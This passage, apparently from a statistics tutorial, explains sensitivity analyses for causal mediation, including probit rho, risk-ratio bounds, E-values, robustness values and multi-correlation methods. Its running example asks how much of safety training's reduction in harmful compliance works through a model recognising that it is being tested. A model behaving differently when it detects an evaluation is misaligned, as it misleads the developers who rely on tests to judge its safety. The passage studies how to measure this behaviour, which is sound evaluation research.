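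The right interval depends on the claim. A developer deciding whether to release this particular model can use the narrower one, because users will interact with this model rather than a typical product of the method. A developer who wants to recommend the training step to others, or apply it to the next model, needs several training runs and should resample runs as well as prompts. Varying ρ cannot replace the extra runs. If one run happened to produce an unusually wordy model, and wordiness affected both scores in every response, β1 and β2 would include that effect as part of the effect of training, but r would not change, and neither would the indirect effect's break point.

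## Bounds for behaviours counted as yes or no

Many safety evaluations record only whether a model complied with a harmful request or refused it. Suppose the developer uses this outcome instead of the harm score, with Y = 1 for compliance. The untrained version complies with 40% of the prompts and the trained version with 16%. A linear model is poorly suited to this outcome because it can predict proportions below 0 or above 1.

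### What ρ becomes in a probit model

Imai and colleagues extend ρ to this case with a probit model, which treats the yes-or-no outcome as the visible result of a continuous score that nobody observes. Call that score Y*, the model's propensity to comply. The equation for M stays as in the linear model, and Y* replaces the harm score in the other:

Y* = α3 + β3T + γM + ε3

Y = 1 if Y* is above 0, and Y = 0 otherwise

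Both errors are normal and ρ is still their correlation, but ε3 is now the error in a hidden propensity. Because the propensity has no unit, the analyst sets its scale by convention, usually by giving ε3 a variance of 1.

On the hidden scale, the linear formula for ρ still works. Suppose, as before, that training raises the recognition score by 0.50 standard deviations, and that within each version recognition has a correlation of −0.30 with the propensity to comply. Converting propensities back into proportions with the normal curve gives these results, with effects in percentage points:

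| Assumed ρ | Compliance of the trained version if recognition stayed at the untrained level | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 16% | −24 | 0 |
| 0 | 20% | −20 | −4 |
| +0.30 | 24% | −16 | −8 |
| +0.60 | 31% | −9 | −15 |
| +0.78 | 40% | 0 | −24 |

The indirect effect again reaches zero when ρ equals a correlation that can be estimated from the data, but here it is the correlation of recognition with the propensity, not with the recorded zeros and ones. Using the zeros and ones would give −0.24 for a version that complies half the time, −0.18 for one that complies 10% of the time and −0.10 for one that complies 2% of the time, although the break point is −0.30 in all three. To find the break point, the developer fits a probit regression of Y on T and M. If g is the slope on M and σ2 is the residual standard deviation of recognition, the break point is gσ2/√(1 +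 g²σ2²).

To argue that ρ is below 0.78, a developer has to judge a correlation with an unobserved quantity. In the linear model, the analyst can compare a confounder's claimed share of variance with the recorded spread of harm scores. Here the share refers to the variance of the propensity, which the analyst set by convention. The same shift in propensity also changes compliance by different amounts at different base rates. Lowering the propensity by 0.15 reduces compliance from 20% to 16% in this example, but from 2% to 1.4% in a model that rarely complies.

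The propensity may not exist. A model's refusal might be determined before it writes anything, the possibility Jonnalagadda raised. Its behaviour would then depend on something closer to a binary state, which a normally distributed error would describe poorly. If instead a grader scored harm from 0 to 10 and the developer counted everything above 5 as compliance, a real score underlies the outcome, and the developer should analyse that score.

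### A bound without a model of the confounder

In *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, Ding and VanderWeele (2016) object that the ρ method relies on restrictive modelling assumptions. Their alternative does not restrict the form of the confounding. U can be one hidden cause or several, and M can be a score or a yes-or-no variable.

The bounds still require that training leave U unchanged, that T be unrelated to U, as it is here, and that U and the measured covariates together account for all the confounding. They also require the cross-world assumption that, given U, a prompt's potential compliance under one version is independent of the recognition it would have drawn from the other. Nobody can verify this last assumption, even by experiment (*Bounds for causal mediation effects*, 2025).

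The effects are now ratios of probabilities, called risk ratios:

Direct effect = P[Y(1, M(0)) = 1] / P[Y(0, M(0)) = 1]

Indirect effect = P[Y(1, M(1)) = 1] / P[Y(1, M(0)) = 1]

Their product is the total effect, here 16/40 = 0.40.

For simplicity, suppose recognition is also yes or no. It appears in 20% of the untrained version's responses and 40% of the trained version's. The trained version complies in 24% of responses without recognition and 4% of those with it. If recognition had stayed at the untrained level, the trained version's compliance would apparently be 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 4% = 20%. The estimated direct ratio is therefore 20/40 = 0.50, and the estimated indirect ratio is 16/20 = 0.80.

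The weak point is the use of the 24% and the 4%, which describe the prompts on which the *trained* version did or did not show recognition. The direct effect needs the trained version's compliance on the prompts where the *untrained* version did or did not show recognition, and those may be different prompts. Two parameters limit how much this difference can affect the estimate.

The outcome ratio links U with Y. Among the trained version's responses at one level of recognition, it divides the compliance rate at the value of U with the most compliance by the rate at the value with the least. The parameter is the largest such ratio at any level of recognition:

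RR(UY) = max over m of [max over u of P(Y = 1 | T = 1, m, u) / min over u of P(Y = 1 | T = 1, m, u)]

The imbalance ratio links T with U given M. It measures how differently the two versions' prompts are made up once the analysis compares responses with equal recognition:

RR(TU) = max over m and u of [P(u | T = 1, m) / P(u | T = 0, m)]

### Why the imbalance ratio can differ from 1

Both versions answer the same prompts, so T and U are unrelated across all responses, but they can still be related among responses that show recognition.

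Suppose half of the prompts are obvious and half subtle. The untrained version shows recognition on 35% of the obvious prompts and 5% of the subtle ones, and the trained version on 50% and 30%. These rates average to the 20% and 40% above. Among responses that show recognition, obvious prompts make up 35/40 = 87.5% in the untrained version but 50/80 = 62.5% in the trained one, because training makes recognition much more common on subtle prompts. Selecting responses by M therefore links training to the other cause of M, how obvious the prompt is. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as M, a collider, and they call the association created by conditioning on it collider bias.

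In this example the imbalance ratio is 3, because subtle prompts make up 37.5% of the trained version's responses with recognition and 12.5% of the untrained version's. The ratio would be 1 if training did not change recognition on any prompt. Ding and VanderWeele cite a result by Greenland that collider bias is usually weaker than both the treatment's effect on the mediator and the confounder's. This example is an exception, because training only doubles the rate of recognition but the imbalance ratio is 3.

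### The bounding factor

Ding and VanderWeele combine the two parameters into a bounding factor:

B = RR(TU) × RR(UY) / [RR(TU) + RR(UY) − 1]

The factor B never exceeds the smaller of the two ratios, and it is 1 if either ratio is 1. The true direct ratio is at least its estimate divided by B, and the true indirect ratio is at most its estimate times B.

That protects a claim that a treatment *raises* the outcome. Safety training should lower compliance, so the developer worries that the true direct ratio is higher than 0.50 and closer to 1. Ding and VanderWeele suggest swapping the labels of the two treatment levels. This gives a valid bound, but on the direct effect with recognition held at the *trained* version's level.

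*Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding* (Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2024) gives the upper limit for the direct effect defined above. The true direct ratio is at most the estimated ratio times B, provided that the imbalance ratio has the untrained version in the numerator, as P(u | T = 0, m) / P(u | T = 1, m). The choice of numerator matters because, with the obvious and subtle prompts, the imbalance ratio is 3 with one version in the numerator and 87.5/62.5 = 1.4 with the other.

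Suppose the developer is willing to assume that this reversed imbalance ratio is no more than 2 and the outcome ratio no more than 3. Then

B = (2 × 3)/(2 + 3 − 1) = 1.5

and the true direct ratio is at most 0.50 × 1.5 = 0.75. Training would still cut compliance by at least a quarter without any help from recognition, from 40% to 30% or lower. Since the total ratio stays at 0.40, the indirect ratio is at least 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53.

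The 1.5 comes from a worst case. Suppose that, at some level of recognition, all of the untrained version's responses come from long staged scenarios, compared with half of the trained version's, and that the trained version is three times as likely to comply in these scenarios as on other prompts. If its compliance rate on other prompts is 1 unit, its rate in the scenarios is 3. The estimate uses the average of the two, which is 2, but the correct figure is 3, which is 1.5 times as large.

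Most confounders with the same two ratios bias the estimate less. Suppose subtle prompts are three times as likely as obvious ones to draw compliance from the trained version, whether or not it shows recognition. With an imbalance ratio of 1.4, B is 1.24 and the upper limit on the direct ratio is 0.62. The true ratio, calculated from the full set of invented figures, is 0.499, almost exactly the estimate. The upper limit is much higher because the bound applies the worst imbalance to every response, although only a fifth of the untrained version's responses show recognition. The bound also ignores the direction of the bias, and obviousness biases the estimate in the opposite direction to the one the upper limit allows for.

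To allow for sampling error, the developer multiplies both ends of the confidence interval by the same factor. If the interval for the direct ratio ran from 0.40 to 0.625, its upper end would become 0.94, which is still below 1.

### E-values

Without values for the two ratios, a developer can ask how large they would have to be. VanderWeele and Ding, in *Sensitivity analysis in observational research*, introduced the E-value for this purpose. If a hidden cause has the same risk ratio with the treatment as with the outcome, the E-value is the lowest ratio at which it could account for their whole association. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

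E-value = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

If the ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first, as Mathur, Ding and colleagues (2018) advise in *Website and R Package for Computing E-Values*.

The same expression applies to the direct effect, with the imbalance and outcome ratios as the two associations. Moving the direct ratio from 0.50 to 1 requires a bounding factor of 2. If the imbalance and outcome ratios both equal E, the factor is E²/(2E − 1), and setting this to 2 gives E = 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. Unequal pairs such as 3 and 4 or 2.5 and 6 also give a factor of 2, but neither ratio can be less than 2.

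The other figures a developer might report come from the same formula. For the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, 0.625, the E-value is 2.58. If the release decision requires a direct ratio of 0.75 or lower, the relevant factor is 1.5 and the threshold is 2.37. The indirect ratio of 0.80 has an E-value of only 1.81, so the claim that recognition contributes to the improvement is easier to explain away than the claim that training works without it. (For the indirect effect, the imbalance ratio has the trained version on top.)

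Ding and VanderWeele apply the method to a genetic variant that raises the risk of lung cancer, with smoking as the mediator. The estimated direct ratio was 1.72, with an interval from 1.34 to 2.21, so the E-values are 2.83 for the estimate and 2.02 for the lower limit. Because earlier work found only a weak link between the variant and smoking, they consider an imbalance ratio of at most 1.40. The outcome ratio would then have to reach 8.93 to bring the lower limit to 1. The paper also says an outcome ratio of 11.47 would explain away the estimate itself, but by its own formula no outcome ratio is large enough, because the bounding factor cannot exceed the imbalance ratio of 1.40. The estimated direct effect of an intervention can therefore be very hard to explain away when the intervention barely changes the mediator.

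E-values depend on how the developer codes the outcome. A direct effect that lowers compliance from 40% to 20% also raises refusal from 60% to 80%. Counting refusals instead of compliance therefore changes the ratio to 1.33 and lowers the E-value from 3.41 to 2.00, even though the responses and models are the same. Neither E-value is wrong, since the outcome ratio also changes when it refers to refusal, but someone who reads only the E-value will not know that it depends on the coding.

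Sjölander and Waernbaum's application has the same feature. They coded the outcome as the *absence* of heart disease in a trial that randomised 3,806 people to a cholesterol drug or placebo. The published counts give a direct ratio of about 1.01 and an E-value of about 1.14. (The paper prints the E-value as 1.01, which does not follow from its formula.) Coded as the presence of heart disease, the same counts give a ratio of 0.85 and an E-value of 1.64.

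Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, reports odds ratios, which can also lead to errors. The odds ratio for the direct effect here is 0.375. Putting it straight into the formula gives 4.77 instead of the correct 3.41. For outcomes with a frequency of 15% or more, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first, and the formula then gives 2.65. A developer who has the compliance rates can avoid the approximation by dividing one rate by the other.

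An E-value can also make a result look weaker than it is. In an example from Sjölander and Waernbaum, the direct ratio is 1.39 and the E-value is a modest 2.13, yet the observed proportions alone rule out a direct effect of zero, however strong the confounder is. They also derived tighter bounds for yes-or-no mediators and tested them on a million randomly generated distributions. The tighter lower limit excluded a zero direct effect in 26% of cases, and the simple one in 25%. For upper limits, the figures were 23% and 22%. The simple formula therefore loses little in most cases, and in the running example both versions give 0.75.

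### Mediational E-values

Few developers could say whether an imbalance ratio of 2 is plausible, because they would have to imagine how the mix of prompts differs between versions among responses with equal recognition. They could more easily estimate how much more often obvious prompts lead to recognition than subtle ones do, and raters could help with that estimate.

Smith and VanderWeele (2019), in *Mediational E-values*, keep the same formula but replace the imbalance ratio with a ratio that measures this direct relationship between the confounder and the mediator. The theorem no longer guarantees the bound after this substitution, so they tested it with an exhaustive numerical search over simulated mediation effects. The bound held in over 99% of cases.

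The 99% figure is a share of simulated scenarios, not the probability that the bound holds in a particular evaluation. If training changes recognition very unevenly across prompts, the evaluation could resemble one of the rare scenarios where the bound failed. A developer who suspects this can use the imbalance ratio instead, for which the bound is proved.

With this substitution, the 3.41 means that a hidden cause would need risk ratios of roughly 3.41 with both recognition and compliance, beyond what the measured covariates capture, to explain away the direct effect. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older workers in Germany, reports a mediational E-value of 1.92 (1.67 for the confidence interval) for the indirect effect of education on physical health among women. According to the study, a confounder of that strength "would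 completely explain away" the effect, but "could" is more accurate because the formula describes the worst case. A later section covers the dispute over how to read such thresholds.

### Choosing between ρ and risk ratios

The type of outcome usually determines whether ρ or risk ratios are the better choice. ρ is better for a graded score that is roughly linear in recognition, because it gives an estimate of both effects at every assumed strength of confounding. Risk ratios are the better default for a yes-or-no outcome, because they are based on measurable rates and do not depend on a hidden propensity.

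Modelling assumptions can reverse the choice of method. If a plot of harm against recognition is clearly curved, Ding and VanderWeele's bound can also be used for positive scores, with ratios of average scores in place of ratios of probabilities, provided the score has a meaningful zero. For yes-or-no behaviours, probit ρ's extra assumptions are justified when the developer can defend the sign of the confounding, which the ratio bound does not take into account. If obviousness is the dominant hidden cause, for example, ρ is negative, and by the table above the direct effect is a fall of at least 20 points.

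A developer who needs a guaranteed minimum for the direct effect can get one from the ratio bound by using the imbalance ratio with the untrained version in the numerator. The minimum can be stated as a ratio or in percentage points. For the total effect of an intervention that the developer did not control, ρ is not useful, and the appropriate measure is the ordinary E-value with T and Y as the two variables.

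If nobody can defend a value for any of these parameters, it is still possible to use bounds that don't need them. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* develops some for unmeasured confounding of the mediator, but they can be very wide. In the running example, Sjölander and Waernbaum's parameter-free limits allow a direct ratio anywhere from 0 to 1.86, so they cannot rule out that training, apart from its effect on recognition, made the model more compliant.

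## When the intervention shares hidden causes with the behaviour

In the evaluations described so far, the developer decided which version of the model answered each prompt, so no hidden cause could influence T. Many safety comparisons lack that control. An outside researcher might collect a hundred released models, find that those with more safety training do less harm, and credit the training. But companies that invest more in safety training may also have better data, larger budgets or newer models, and each of these could also reduce harm. Varying ρ does not help, because the total effect is in doubt here and varying ρ leaves it unchanged.

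### What determined who got the intervention

To check for this problem, the analyst asks what determined whether each unit (a conversation, a response or a whole model) received the intervention. If the evaluators assigned the intervention at random, or by design ran every prompt both with and without it, T shares no hidden causes with recognition or harm. If something else determined assignment, the analyst has to ask whether it could also affect recognition or harm.

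Suppose a developer adds a warning to the system prompt in a random half of live conversations. The two groups then contain the same mix of users and requests on average, so T is unconfounded, as the first half of sequential ignorability requires. The second half requires M to be unconfounded given T. Randomising the warning does not ensure this, because obvious requests still lead to more recognition and less harm.

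Details of the set-up can undo the randomisation. If a classifier adds the warning whenever a request looks dangerous, the danger of the request influences both T and harm, so the warning will seem to make the model worse. If the developer warns in 90% of conversations on risky topics and 50% of the rest, assignment is random only within each kind of topic, so the covariates, X, must include the topic. Dropping conversations that users abandoned is a mistake, because the warning may influence who stays.

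A user who meets a refusal in one conversation may rephrase the request in the next, so a warning in one conversation can affect harm in another. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) lists the absence of such spillovers, called no interference, among the assumptions needed to interpret any comparison causally. Assigning the warning by user instead of by conversation would prevent most of these spillovers.

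In the running example, one base model answers the same prompts with and without safety training, which ensures the first half but not the second. The two versions also share an architecture and pretraining data. König and colleagues observe that ablations, experiments that change one part of the training and keep the rest, usually meet the conditions for a causal interpretation by construction.

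However, the two versions must differ only in the intervention. If the trained version also received extra coding data, or the developer sampled its answers at a different temperature or used a newer grader for them, T stands for all the differences combined.

Comparing released models does not by itself isolate the effect of an intervention, because companies chose whether to use it for their own reasons, and the models also differ in size, data, age and much else.

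| Design | What determines T | Is T unconfounded? | Is M unconfounded, given T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime measure randomised across conversations | A random number | Yes, on average | Not guaranteed |
| One base model with and without training, same prompts | The developer's plan | Yes, for these two versions | Not guaranteed |
| Released models that differ in much besides the intervention | Each company's circumstances and choices | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

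The ρ analysis suits the designs in the top two rows. In the bottom row, the total effect needs a sensitivity analysis of its own, and the split needs a method that allows for hidden causes of T.

### Calendar time

König and colleagues treat research on large models as a problem of causal inference, and one of the research strategies they examine is the comparison of models that other people trained. Its central assumption is exchangeability:

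Y(t) ⊥ T for every t

In words, the outcome a model would have under a given treatment is unrelated to the treatment it actually received. The first half of sequential ignorability extends this assumption to the mediator, but requires it to hold only among models with the same measured covariates.

Their leading example of a violation is calendar time, which influences both a model's architecture and its benchmark score. Newer families of models need much less computation than older ones to reach a given score, but their architectures may not be the reason, because training data changed over the same years. Several studies suggest that developers increasingly choose data that resembles the benchmark tasks. Architecture and score would therefore be correlated even if architecture made no difference.

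Safety comparisons can go wrong in the same way. A recent model is more likely to have had a recently invented kind of safety training. It is probably also more capable, which may help it recognise tests and tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Calendar time would then affect T, M and Y, so part of the association between any two of them would be spurious.

Release dates are easy to look up and include in X, but adjusting for them may not help much. If nearly every model released after a certain date had the intervention and nearly none released before it did, there are few models of the same age that differ in whether they had it. Sequential ignorability includes a requirement, called conditional positivity, that rules out such gaps. The date is also only a proxy for the data, skills and methods that changed with it, which are harder to find out. König and colleagues point out that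 developers of open models often don't disclose their data mix, and that developers of proprietary models routinely keep even the number of parameters secret.

Choosing which models to publish can create a spurious association even without a common cause. König and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and colleagues that some laboratories test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. A safety threshold for release would have a related effect. Imagine that half of all models have the safety training and, independently, half have unusually clean data. A model with neither has a harm score of 6, and each lowers the score by 2. Companies release only models that score 4 or less.

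Every released model without the training must then have clean data, so it scores 4. Released models that received the training score 4 or 2, depending on their data, and average 3. The comparison shows a benefit of 1 point when the true benefit is 2, so the hidden difference here makes the training look less effective than it is.

### A spurious total effect that survives every ρ

A small example shows how the ρ analysis fails when T has a hidden cause. Each unit is a released model. T is how much safety training it had, M is its average test recognition, and Y is its average harm score, reversed so that higher means safer. U is the general technical progress behind the model, which increases over calendar time. All four variables are standardised. U correlates at 0.6 with each of T, M and Y, which have no effect on one another.

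Any two of T, M and Y then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, entirely because of U. The observed residual correlation is

r = (0.36 − 0.36²)/(1 − 0.36²) ≈ 0.26

The regressions of Y and M on T both have a slope of 0.36 and the same residual standard deviation. With these inputs, the ρ formula gives:

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.61 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
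| 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| (True effects) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula doesn't return the true total effect of zero for any value of ρ, because it uses the slope from the regression of Y on T as the total effect. That is right only if the error terms are unrelated to T, and here both errors include U, which is correlated with T.

At ρ = 0.26 the indirect effect is correctly zero, but the direct effect is 0.36. A researcher who accepted this row would draw the most reassuring conclusion available, that safety training makes models safer and none of the benefit depends on test recognition, when in fact the training did nothing. Knowing the true correlation between the hidden influences on M and Y, which is 0.36, would not help either, because entering it gives a direct effect of 0.40 and a slightly negative indirect effect.

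The same example shows why researchers cannot detect the problem from the data alone. In a second world with no hidden cause, one unit of training raises recognition by 0.36, and one unit of either training or recognition raises safety by about 0.26. Every pair of variables again has a correlation of 0.36. If the variables are normal, the two worlds produce exactly the same data, although training improves safety only in the second. More generally, König and colleagues state that exchangeability is untestable from observational data alone. Researchers can assess it only with experiments or with knowledge of how the data arose.

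Adjusting for the release date would remove only part of the bias. If the date has a correlation of 0.8 with U and no other link to T, M or Y, including it in the regression lowers the estimated total effect from 0.36 to 0.17. An analyst who saw this drop might suspect that some of the remaining 0.17 is also spurious, but could not tell from the data how much.

### The robustness value

A sensitivity analysis for the total effect asks how strongly U would have to be related to T and Y to explain the estimate away. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure both links as shares of variance. Write R²(T~U) for the share of the variance in T that U explains, and R²(Y~U | T) for the share that U explains of the variance in Y left over by T. (If the regression includes covariates, both are shares of what the covariates leave over.) The size of the bias in the slope of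 Y on T is then

√[R²(Y~U | T) × R²(T~U) / (1 − R²(T~U))] × sd(Y | T)/sd(T)

where sd(Y | T) is the standard deviation of the residuals from regressing Y on T.

The robustness value summarises this formula in one number. It is the share of residual variance that a confounder must explain in both T and Y to bring the estimate to zero, if the two shares are equal. To find it, compute f, the t-value of the slope divided by the square root of the regression's degrees of freedom. The bias equals the whole estimate when the square root in the formula equals f. Calling the common share RV and setting RV/√(1 − RV) = f gives a quadratic equation, whose solution is

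RV = ½ [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

In the example, T explains 0.36² ≈ 13% of the variance in Y, so f = √(0.13/0.87) ≈ 0.39 and RV ≈ 0.32. A hidden cause that explained 32% of the variance in the amount of safety training, and 32% of the remaining variance in safety, would account for the entire estimate. Halving f before computing RV shows that a hidden cause would need to explain about 18% of each to halve the estimate.

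A confounder cannot remove the effect if both of its shares are below the robustness value, but it may do so if only one of them is. U in the example explains 36% of T and only 26% of the remaining variance in Y, yet it produces the whole association. The two shares also affect the bias differently. A hidden cause that explained *all* the remaining variance in Y would need to explain only 13% of T to remove the effect, but one that explained nearly all of T could do so with a very weak link to Y. Readers who compare a suspected cause with the 32% robustness value should therefore put both shares into the bias formula, unless both are clearly above 32% or both are clearly below it.

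Released models differ in many ways at once, and the 32% applies to all the hidden differences together. In *sensemakr*, the guide to software for this analysis, Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett explain that several confounders, even with non-linear effects, bias the estimate no more than a single one with the same total explanatory power. The researcher therefore doesn't have to list every hidden cause. But the threshold is also easier to reach, because a company's budget, data, staff and release date could jointly explain a third of the variation in safety training even if none of them does so alone.

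Collecting more models would not raise the 32%, because, as Cinelli and Hazlett stress, sample size has no bearing on robustness to confounding. One can also compute a robustness value for the confidence interval by first subtracting from f the critical t-value divided by the square root of one less than the degrees of freedom. With 20 models, this value is 0 because the example's 95% interval already includes zero. It rises to about 17% with 100 models and 28% with 1,000, and approaches 32% as the sample grows.

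The choice of unit of analysis matters more. If someone compares 10,000 responses from one model that had the intervention with 10,000 from another company's model that did not, software will treat them as 20,000 observations and may print a high robustness value. But every difference between the two models coincides exactly with the intervention indicator T. Company identity explains 100% of the variance in T, more than any robustness value, so a high value does not rule out confounding by those differences. A useful analysis needs many models, with the intervention not coinciding with the other differences between them.

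The formula assumes a linear regression. The E-value, which takes its place for yes-or-no outcomes, needs the same care about units.

### Three error correlations

Dividing the total effect between routes is harder, because a hidden cause may link T with M, M with Y, or T with Y. Lindmark, de Luna and Eriksson (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects*, give each link its own correlation. They add a third equation to the usual two, a probit model of who receives the treatment, with its own error term. The three parameters are then the correlations between the errors of

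- the treatment and mediator models
- the mediator and outcome models, which is the familiar ρ
- the treatment and outcome models.

If sequential ignorability holds, all three are zero.

The analyst fixes one correlation at a chosen value, estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, and computes the direct and indirect effects from them. Repeating this over a range of values produces a curve. Lindmark and her co-authors also combine the 95% confidence intervals from across the range into one wider *uncertainty interval*, which allows for sampling error and for confounding within that range.

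The original method applies when the treatment, mediator and outcome are all binary. It assumes that each pair of errors is jointly normal and that the regression models are correct. It varies one correlation at a time and assumes that the other two kinds of confounding are absent.

Lindmark and colleagues' application shows how misleading ρ can be by itself. They used records of 6,432 men in the Swedish stroke register to ask whether living alone worsens the outcome of a stroke because help comes later and the stroke is more severe on arrival. The mediator was lowered consciousness at admission, and the outcome was death or dependence in daily activities three months later. For a man of average age without a university education, living alone raised the risk by an estimated 5.0 percentage points. The indirect effect, through lowered consciousness, made up an estimated 1.5 of those points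 (95% interval 0.6 to 2.4).

The indirect effect stayed significant until the mediator–outcome correlation (ρ) reached 0.64, so it would have seemed robust in a study that reported only ρ. But a treatment–mediator correlation of just 0.04 removed its significance, and above 0.16 the effect was significantly negative. Living in a remote place could produce such a correlation if men there are more likely to live alone and take longer to reach a hospital.

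The direct effect of 3.5 points was sensitive mainly to confounding between treatment and outcome. It lost significance at a treatment–outcome correlation of 0.02 and reversed above 0.14, whereas the mediator–outcome correlation had to be below −0.90 to make it non-significant. Social disadvantage that the education variable missed could plausibly account for a treatment–outcome correlation of 0.02.

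A later paper, *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding in causal mediation analysis* (Lindmark, 2021), extends the method to graded mediators and outcomes, such as the 0–10 scores in the running example. In simulations, hidden causes of treatment and mediator mostly biased the indirect effect, while hidden causes of treatment and outcome mostly biased the direct effect. A safety researcher can use this to decide which correlation to defend first. If the claim is that some improvement does not depend on test recognition, it is the correlation between treatment and outcome.

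The stroke study's contrast between correlations does not appear in every study. Lindmark also studied 385 people after a divorce, to test whether anxious attachment to the former partner led to unwanted pursuit by causing distress during the break-up. The indirect effect was 8.8 percentage points, and its interval included zero at a correlation of about 0.3, whether the hidden cause linked treatment with mediator or mediator with outcome.

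Calendar time exposes the main limitation of varying one correlation at a time. In the example with the 0.6 correlations, a linear version of the method produces three curves, and each has one quantity that cannot move:

| Correlation that varies | What it can correct | What stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment–mediator | Effect of training on recognition | Direct effect stays at 0.26 |
| Mediator–outcome (ρ) | Effect of recognition on safety | Total effect stays at 0.36 |
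| Treatment–outcome | Direct effect | Indirect effect stays at 0.10 |

None of the curves passes through the true point, where both effects are zero. The method works best when one kind of confounding is the main worry, for example if companies' reasons for adopting the training affect harm but have little to do with test recognition. Lindmark lists analysing all three kinds at once as future work.

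### Three shares of variance

Zhang and Ding allow one hidden cause to affect the treatment, mediator and outcome together. They build on the bias formula behind the robustness value and describe U by three shares:

- R²(T~U), the share of the variance in T that U explains
- R²(M~U | T), the share it explains of the variance in M left over by T
- R²(Y~U | T, M), the share it explains of the variance in Y left over by T and M

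The last of these refers to variance that the researcher can observe, unlike the outcome share in the translation of ρ.

The correction then works on one regression slope at a time. For the effect of T on M, the researcher takes the observed slope and adds or subtracts

√[R²(M~U | T) × R²(T~U) / (1 − R²(T~U))] × sd(M | T)/sd(T)

and for the effect of M on Y,

√[R²(Y~U | T, M) × R²(M~U | T) / (1 − R²(M~U | T))] × sd(Y | T, M)/sd(M | T)

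The indirect effect is the product of the two corrected slopes. The sign of each correction depends on the direction of the confounding. A researcher who cannot justify a direction uses the less favourable sign.

The direct effect needs an additional step. Its bias depends on R²(T~U | M), the link between U and the treatment among units with the same level of the mediator. Comparing units with equal M distorts that link, by the collider bias that also complicated the imbalance ratio, so few people could judge its size. Zhang and Ding show how to calculate it from quantities that are easier to think about:

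R²(T~U | M) = 1 − [1 − R²(T~U)] × [1 − R²(M~U | T)] / [1 − (v2 ± v1)²]

with v1 = √[R²(T~U) × R²(M~T)] and v2 = √[R²(M~U | T) × (1 − R²(T~U)) × (1 − R²(M~T))]. The only new term, R²(M~T), is the share of the variance in the mediator that the treatment explains, which comes from the data. The result goes into a formula of the same form as the other two:

√[R²(Y~U | T, M) × R²(T~U | M) / (1 − R²(T~U | M))] × sd(Y | T, M)/sd(T | M)

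In the example, U explains 36% of the variance in T, 26% of the variance in M left after accounting for T, and 21% of the variance in Y left after accounting for both T and M. With these shares and the right signs, the corrections are 0.36 for the effect of training on recognition, 0.26 for the effect of recognition on safety and 0.26 for the direct effect. Each correction equals the corresponding observed slope, so all three effects become zero. This was not possible with ρ or the separate correlations. The researcher would have to guess the shares, because, as Zhang and Ding prove, the data are compatible with any values of the three from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

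The method describes slopes in linear regressions. If the true relationships are curved, these slopes only summarise the effects. As with ρ, the treatment must not change the hidden cause. If T is assigned at random, R²(T~U) is zero, so the first correction disappears and the analysis becomes similar to the one with ρ.

Zhang and Ding summarise the result with an R-value, the smallest ceiling on all three shares that would still let a hidden cause bring the effect to zero when the signs are as unfavourable as possible. They search over combinations of shares because setting all three to the same value does not always produce the worst case. In the example, the R-value is about 18% for the direct effect and 24% for the indirect one, compared with a robustness value of 32% for the total. The claim that safety training helps other than through test recognition is therefore less well supported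 than the claim that it helps at all, and both claims are false in this example.

The main illustration uses a survey of 364 people in the International Wellbeing Study to examine whether positive life events make people happier by making them more grateful. The events were not randomly assigned, and the analysis included no covariates.

| | Estimate (95% interval) | R-value for the estimate | R-value for the interval |
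|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.269 (0.132 to 0.406) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Indirect effect through gratitude | 0.215 (0.131 to 0.299) | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The direct effect is larger but easier to explain away. A hidden cause such as a cheerful temperament could reduce it to zero while explaining no more than 16% of the relevant variance in events, gratitude or happiness. By comparison, Zhang and Ding report that gratitude explained 25% of the variance in happiness that life events did not explain, and life events explained 9% of the variance in gratitude. They give no general threshold for a safe R-value because it depends on the study and its covariates.

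### Changing the comparison

Sensitivity parameters show how strong a hidden cause of T must be to change a conclusion, but a better comparison can remove the bias from some hidden causes. A difference-in-differences design, for example, replaces exchangeability with the assumption that the groups would have changed in parallel without the intervention. Suppose one company adopts a safety training method between two releases, and its harm score falls from 6 to 4. Over the same months, the score of a second company that does not adopt it falls from 5 to 4. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves an estimated reduction of 1 point. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that improved both companies' models equally over those months, including the shared part of calendar time. The estimate would still include the effect of any other improvement that only the first company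 made, such as better data.

A researcher with some computing power can instead train a small model with and without the intervention. The researcher then controls T, and ρ is again a suitable parameter for the split. König and colleagues say the drawback is weaker external validity, meaning that the effect may differ in a larger model or with another training recipe. Some behaviours appear only above a certain scale, so researchers cannot study them in small models. This particularly matters for test recognition, because a small model that almost never recognises a test has no indirect effect to measure.

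Applying the intervention to a finished open model avoids the problem of scale but may change the intervention. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where experimenters often fine-tune a model on private data as a cheap substitute for including the data in pretraining. Fine-tuning usually repeats each text many times, while pretraining may use it only once, and the model then typically forgets it quickly. These experiments therefore overestimate how much private data leaks. Likewise, even a correct estimate of the effect of a brief round of safety fine-tuning may not apply to the longer process a company uses.

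Even without confounding, a comparison of released models would estimate an average effect over many companies' training recipes. König and colleagues note that such effects can vary substantially between model families. A developer deciding about one model needs the effect for that model's recipe, which the paired comparison on the same prompts estimates directly.

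## Prompt choice and contaminated training data

A developer who sends the same prompts to both versions controls which version answers, but hidden causes can still affect the results through the choice of prompts and the text in the models' training data. In a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects, ρ can represent such a cause only if the cause has arrows to both recognition (M) and harm (Y) and no arrow to or from the intervention (T).

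### The prompt distribution

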